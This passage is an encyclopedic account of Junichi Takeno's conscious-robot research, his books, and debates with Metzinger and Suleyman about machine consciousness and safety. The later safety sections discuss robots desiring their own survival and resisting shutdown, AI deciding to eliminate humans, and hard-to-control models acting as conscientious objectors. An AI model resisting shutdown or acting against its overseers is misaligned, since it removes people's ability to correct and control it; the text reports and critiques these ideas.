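From 2014 the laboratory also used MoNADs to model psychological conditions, beginning with Keitarou Yoshida and Takeno's work on mental trauma. In 2016 Takahiro Hoshino and Takeno turned to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct identities that take control at different times. They wanted to show how the disorder might begin, and later work added mechanisms to the conscious system to reproduce its onset more fully. Other papers dealt with stalking in 2017 and obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2018.

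Takeno had said that one of his main reasons for studying consciousness was to understand brain disease. Building a working model could help, because researchers would have to state exactly what they think goes wrong. But a programmer can make a system switch between two sets of responses without learning why a patient does. To be useful in medicine, the model would have to predict something about patients that its designers had not built into it, such as what triggers a switch or which memories one identity has that another lacks.

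Illusions are easier to test, because almost anyone can report what they see or feel. In 2015 Hanwen Xu and others in the laboratory studied the thermal grill, a set of alternating warm and cool bars that can feel painfully hot even though none of the bars is that hot. Xu, Daiki Matsumoto and Takeno then worked on Rubin's vase, a picture that looks like either a pale vase or two dark faces in profile.

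At a Moscow conference in August 2017, Takeno announced a program that saw the picture much as a person does, according to MEPhI. He told the university's interviewer that his group had used the MoNAD to explain why people think they see the faces and the vase "simultaneously", and how associative memory works.

Most people see the vase and the faces in turn, so a model has to explain why perception switches. Psychologists have long timed these switches, and one could compare their timing with the program's, but the interview contains no such comparison. Switching at the same intervals as people would be much better evidence that the network works as they do than giving two answers to one picture, which is fairly easy to program.

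## Books, public views and work since leaving Meiji

Takeno described his theory and the mirror experiments at length in *Creation of a Conscious Robot*, published in August 2012. According to the publisher's summary, ordinary computers have no well-defined way to take in different kinds of sensory information, such as sight, hearing and smell (the "binding problem"), and no mechanism for coordinating their behavior towards an object. Takeno offers his conscious system as the solution. But the robot in his best-known experiment sensed its surroundings by infrared, so it had very little information from different senses to combine.

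Before describing his own design, Takeno gives a chapter each to two researchers who produced complicated behavior from simple parts. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles with a light sensor on each side. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a lamp, and if the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up. Onlookers tend to call the first vehicle timid and the second aggressive. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in layers, with higher behaviors able to override lower ones, much as Takeno's settlement module restrains the two modules below it. Braitenberg's example is awkward for Takeno, because if people see fear in a machine with two wires, they should be slow to see a self in one with three MoNADs.

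In the chapter *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, Takeno presents his robot as the world's first to pass his group's tests of mirror image cognition. He was more cautious in his July 2018 essay for Meiji University, where he wrote that the robot judged its reflection to be "something special although it still recognized it as others". This is a much weaker claim than self-recognition, but by 2021 he had returned to the stronger one.

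Five academics endorsed the first edition for its publisher. Alexei Samsonovich, who works on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, called it "paradigm-changing", and Jürgen Manner, who had written a paper with Takeno the year before, thought the robots gave a key to understanding the human brain. Publishers collect such comments to sell books, and neither edition seems to have had an independent review. Takeno told Wendland and colleagues that the physicist Michio Kaku, in his popular book *The Future of the Mind*, describes the mirror experiment as the world's first of its kind. Kaku is not a robotics specialist, so even if Takeno's account is accurate, the description is better evidence that the experiment was well known than that it was the first.

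The second edition appeared ten years later under a new title, *Self-Aware Robots* (Takeno, 2022). It keeps the titles of the first ten chapters and replaces the eleventh, "Observations on Self-awareness", with "Further Developments". It has 420 pages to the old edition's 255, though the larger figure is for an e-book and may include the front matter. It also has a new preface and afterword, and an appendix quoting the Discovery News report. The publisher's description mentions robots that "know the unknown", Pavlovian robots and a model of multiple personality disorder. The work on knowing the unknown is at least partly older, since Akimoto and Takeno published their experiment with the colour black in 2010. The new subtitle, *On the Path to Machine Consciousness*, is more modest than the old title, which presented Takeno as having already created a conscious robot, though he may not have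 chosen either.

### After Meiji

Takeno was a professor at Meiji until March 2021, when he was 70. The Japanese academic year ends in March, so this was probably an ordinary retirement, though his publisher's biography gives no reason for his departure. According to the same biography, he is president of the Heuristics Science Research Institute in Japan.

Takeno was using the institute's name long before he retired. He put it on the cover of his 2006 booklet, with "HRI Press" as the publisher. The contact details were an AOL email address and a page on a consumer internet provider's site, with his own name in the address. This suggests that the institute was a private venture, perhaps with no other staff, which he used as an imprint while he ran his university laboratory. There seems to be no public account of its members, funding or current research.

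Takeno does not appear to have published anything between 2023 and 2026. His last conference paper listed in the dblp bibliography is from 2018, so the second edition may be his latest work on the subject, although an article in Japanese would be easy to miss.

### What the robots would be for

In the 2006 booklet, Takeno imagined interpreter robots that understand jokes and know to avoid talking about disease in a hospital. He also imagined a car that would keep driving safely if its driver lost consciousness, then stop in a safe place nearby. Carmakers now sell a simple version of this, built without a theory of consciousness, that monitors the driver and stops the car.

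His most developed example is care for the elderly. In the 2018 essay he wrote that old people in Japan would become more isolated as the population aged, and that younger people would be too busy to sit with relatives who repeat the same stories. He wrote that talking to the communication robots then on sale was like playing with a "high-performance toy", because they did not recognise the speaker as a person. A conscious robot, he wrote, would always be there, protect its owner from harm and talk with consideration for the owner's dignity and personality.

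Loneliness is a real problem, but how much a robot can help depends mostly on what it does. An old woman can enjoy the company of a machine that remembers her stories and answers kindly, whether or not it experiences listening to her. If the robot does have experiences, Takeno plans to give it the job that younger people do not want, at all hours and without asking it. He doesn't discuss whether anyone would owe it something in return.

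In the 2021 interview, Manner asked whether a self-driving car in an emergency should protect itself and its passengers or other people. Takeno answered that engineers should build human ethical principles into the car, and that it should use them to protect both itself and others. His answer doesn't address emergencies in which the car cannot do both. If it must either hit a wall and injure its passenger or swerve and injure a pedestrian, someone has to have decided beforehand how to weigh the two injuries.

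Takeno argued that a conscious system would be well suited to emergencies because it is aware of itself and others and can assess its possible actions faster than a person. But assessing options faster does not settle whose injury matters more. He added that people could check the car's decision afterwards, although in 2018 he had written that people were losing the ability to tell whether an advanced AI's calculations were correct. A record of the car's reasoning would help people check its decision, but it might not help them tell whether the calculations were correct.

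### Shinto and Astro Boy

Wendland asked Takeno about Shinto, the traditional religion in which natural things have spirits, as European interviewers often do with Japanese roboticists. Takeno answered warily. He said that such ideas exist all over the world and that it would be wrong to trace the core of the Japanese mind to Shinto, because Buddhism had extended it, especially in its view of human beings. In his account, Shinto teaches that people are born pure, and Buddhism teaches that they can develop into something better. He calls the combination "Japanese purism" and thinks it makes Japanese people want to believe that a robot made of ordinary materials could acquire a spirit and develop as a person does.

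This may explain why the project appealed to him, but it fits poorly with his theory that consciousness depends on neurons connected in a particular self-referring way. If any natural thing can have a spirit, a robot should not need a special network to have one.

Takeno hopes to build something closer to Astro Boy, the cartoon robot he identified with as a schoolboy. He listed the character's jet engines, searchlight eyes and machine-gun arms, and added that Astro Boy could "of course" tell good from bad and fought on the side of weak people and weak robots. That moral sense is the hardest part to copy. A Japanese television programme later picked Takeno as one of the researchers building a modern Astro Boy.

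### The argument from safety

Takeno has claimed publicly that robots would be more dangerous without consciousness than with it. He wrote in 2018 that an AI might make the "reasonable" judgement to eliminate human beings. He objected to programming robots with prohibitions as a precaution, because a robot with fixed rules could not react flexibly to situations its programmers had not foreseen, and so would never be a partner to humans.

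He has a point about rules, because a robot that must never grab a person cannot pull a child out of the road. But people often accept less flexibility in return for safety, as when a factory robot stops whenever someone opens the gate to its cage.

The first half of the argument is weaker, because the danger comes from the machine's goal. Suppose a program's only goal is to reduce a city's pollution. It may well calculate that the city would be cleaner without its residents. Making the program conscious would not change that calculation unless it also came to care about the residents, and Takeno does not show that consciousness brings such care. Conscious human beings have often killed one another for reasons that seemed sensible to them.

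Takeno's partial answer is that the robot would share human feelings. According to ict.az's *Japanese scientists are trying to teach the robot self-awareness* (2019), a second-hand report of his remarks to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, he thought a revolt of the machines unlikely if robots knew sympathy and similar emotions. Sympathy probably would help, but by his own account Takeno does not know how to separate the pleasant parts of human consciousness from the rest, so he cannot choose only those. In the 2018 essay he cites Freud for the view that humans desire their own survival and concludes that a robot with human consciousness "would have the same desire". He then asks why people sacrifice themselves for what they love, which he calls a very difficult question. He writes that if researchers solved it, they might be able to build a robot that protects humans by all possible means.

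A few lines later he states flatly that a conscious robot will not threaten people. This does not follow, because he expects the robot to want to survive, which could lead it to oppose anyone who tries to switch it off. He also does not yet know how to build the willingness to sacrifice that might restrain it.

One of the two dangers Takeno described in the 2021 interview is that consciousness could arise unplanned as programs and networks evolve. He believes this could happen more easily and quickly than people suppose, and that such a system would begin to destroy unfamiliar beings because its central emotion would be concerned only with its own existence. He links this to Ray Kurzweil's "singularity", though Kurzweil uses the term for runaway technological change, which need not involve consciousness. His view that consciousness could arise this way seems to conflict with the 2006 booklet,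 where "Not emergent" is one of the headings under "My Standpoint". Takeno may have changed his mind by 2021, or he may have meant only that he designs consciousness into his own robots instead of waiting for it to appear.

Takeno expects a conscious machine built on purpose to have the same desire that makes an accidental one destructive. He would have to show that its designer can add something to keep that desire in check.

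The other danger, he acknowledged, is that people will see the attempt to build conscious robots as a threat in itself. He replied that building and understanding are the same process, as they were for Leonardo da Vinci, and that builders would learn how to control conscious systems. Engineers often do learn by building, as they did with boilers, but they learn about control only from machines that need controlling. Takeno's small robots copied movements and backed away from walls, and none of the published experiments tested whether one would resist being stopped.

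Wendland, who works in technology assessment in Karlsruhe, called this technological optimism. He said it comes easily to the people who make a technology, because they know how it works, while those further away are often sceptical or feel powerless. He asked how Takeno would reassure people who could not learn by building. Takeno replied that he would first have to present some very successful results and then discuss them with people who had concerns. Offering discussion is reasonable, but a successful conscious robot is unlikely to reassure someone who fears that such robots will be built.

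### The case against building them

Thomas Metzinger, a professor emeritus of philosophy at Mainz who was also a guest on Wendland's podcast, thinks nobody should be doing this research yet, mainly because the machines might suffer. Metzinger (2013) asked how engineers could avoid creating conscious suffering, by design or by accident, in systems such as advanced autonomous robots. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

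He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might exist in enormous numbers, and there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering from which to calculate the risk. He concludes that researchers should stop until they understand more, and that they should review the ban as they learn.

Metzinger also gives four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must be capable of states that it wants to end. Finally, it must experience those states as real, unable to gain distance from them by recognising them as representations. He does not claim that these conditions are enough for suffering.

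Takeno claims the first two for his robots and gave them modules for "pain" and "solitude", which are at least named after states a creature would want to end. Nothing in the published designs would let a robot recognise its "pain" as a mere signal. If his claims are right, he may have been making machines that suffer since the 2000s, and he ought to have worried about it. If the robots obviously could not suffer, as most people would probably say of an e-puck with a lit LED, then at least one of the claims is wrong. Metzinger would not wait to find out whether they suffer, since he calls the deliberate creation of artificial conscious selves, "however rudimentary", a red line.

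Takeno and Metzinger both think consciousness could emerge unexpectedly, and both want more research into how it works. Metzinger concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might end up causing such suffering. But they disagree about copying humans. Metzinger suggests that humans crave continued existence because of evolution, and that a rational machine could be intelligent without this craving. If so, a designer worried about machines that fight for survival has a good reason not to model them on the human mind.

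*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies to Metzinger, arguing that his proposal rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated. Its abstract says he believes that conscious artifacts "would bring about" an explosion of human-like suffering. But Metzinger says that there is a risk of such an explosion and that machine suffering might be very unlike ours, which is a weaker claim and harder to refute.

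Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects to a different step. He warned about how the AI company Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*). "AIs are not conscious," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In a later interview, he argued that developers make a model "extremely difficult to control" if they tell it during training that they will protect its welfare and consider its needs (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*). He pointed to Anthropic's guidance that Claude may act as a conscientious objector and called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

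Suleyman's worry about control applies whether or not the machine feels anything, because a program that has learned to act as if it had interests might defend them. This objection applies more strongly to Takeno's proposal than to Anthropic's, because Takeno expects his robot to have a desire to survive from the start. Still, Suleyman is making a prediction about a competitor's product, and the TechSpot report contains no experiment to support it. If a machine did have interests, ignoring them might also make it hard to control.

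His reason for denying machine consciousness would also count against the MoNAD. He said that the only known consciousness is biological and that a matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in a neural network, contains no physical pain network. Takeno thinks consciousness depends on how the units are connected, whatever they are made of, and neither man has a test that would settle the disagreement.

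### Whether it can be done, and when

In August 2017 an interviewer from MEPhI asked Takeno about colleagues who believed a self-aware machine was impossible because the mind has a quantum nature. He called it a very difficult question but said a program could probably represent human consciousness. He could be right even if the brain is quantum, since an ordinary computer can in principle simulate a quantum one, though often far too slowly to be useful. The argument of the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Takeno cites in the 2006 booklet, depends on the stronger claim that the brain does something no computation can reproduce.

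Takeno then weakened his answer by saying that evolution had written this program over many millions of years, and that it "can only work on the hardware, which we do not fully understand yet". If that is true, it is hard to see how any version of the program could have run on a small commercial robot in 2004.

He was just as cautious about dates. He told the same interviewer that his group was "somewhere in the middle" and that creating a full analogue of the human mind was "likely to last forever", because researchers would keep discovering new things about the brain. He compared the work to the mechanical clock, which people improved for six hundred years. In 2021, however, he told Wendland that robots would be conscious in the near future. When Wendland asked how long it would take, he said he could not estimate.

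These statements are compatible if a robot can be conscious without having a complete human mind. But Takeno had been calling his robots conscious since 2005, so it is unclear what he was still expecting in 2021. For safety, he wants researchers to understand consciousness well enough to control it before it emerges on its own. If it could emerge soon, but fully understanding it may take forever, they will have to control it with a partial understanding, and he does not say how much understanding would be enough.
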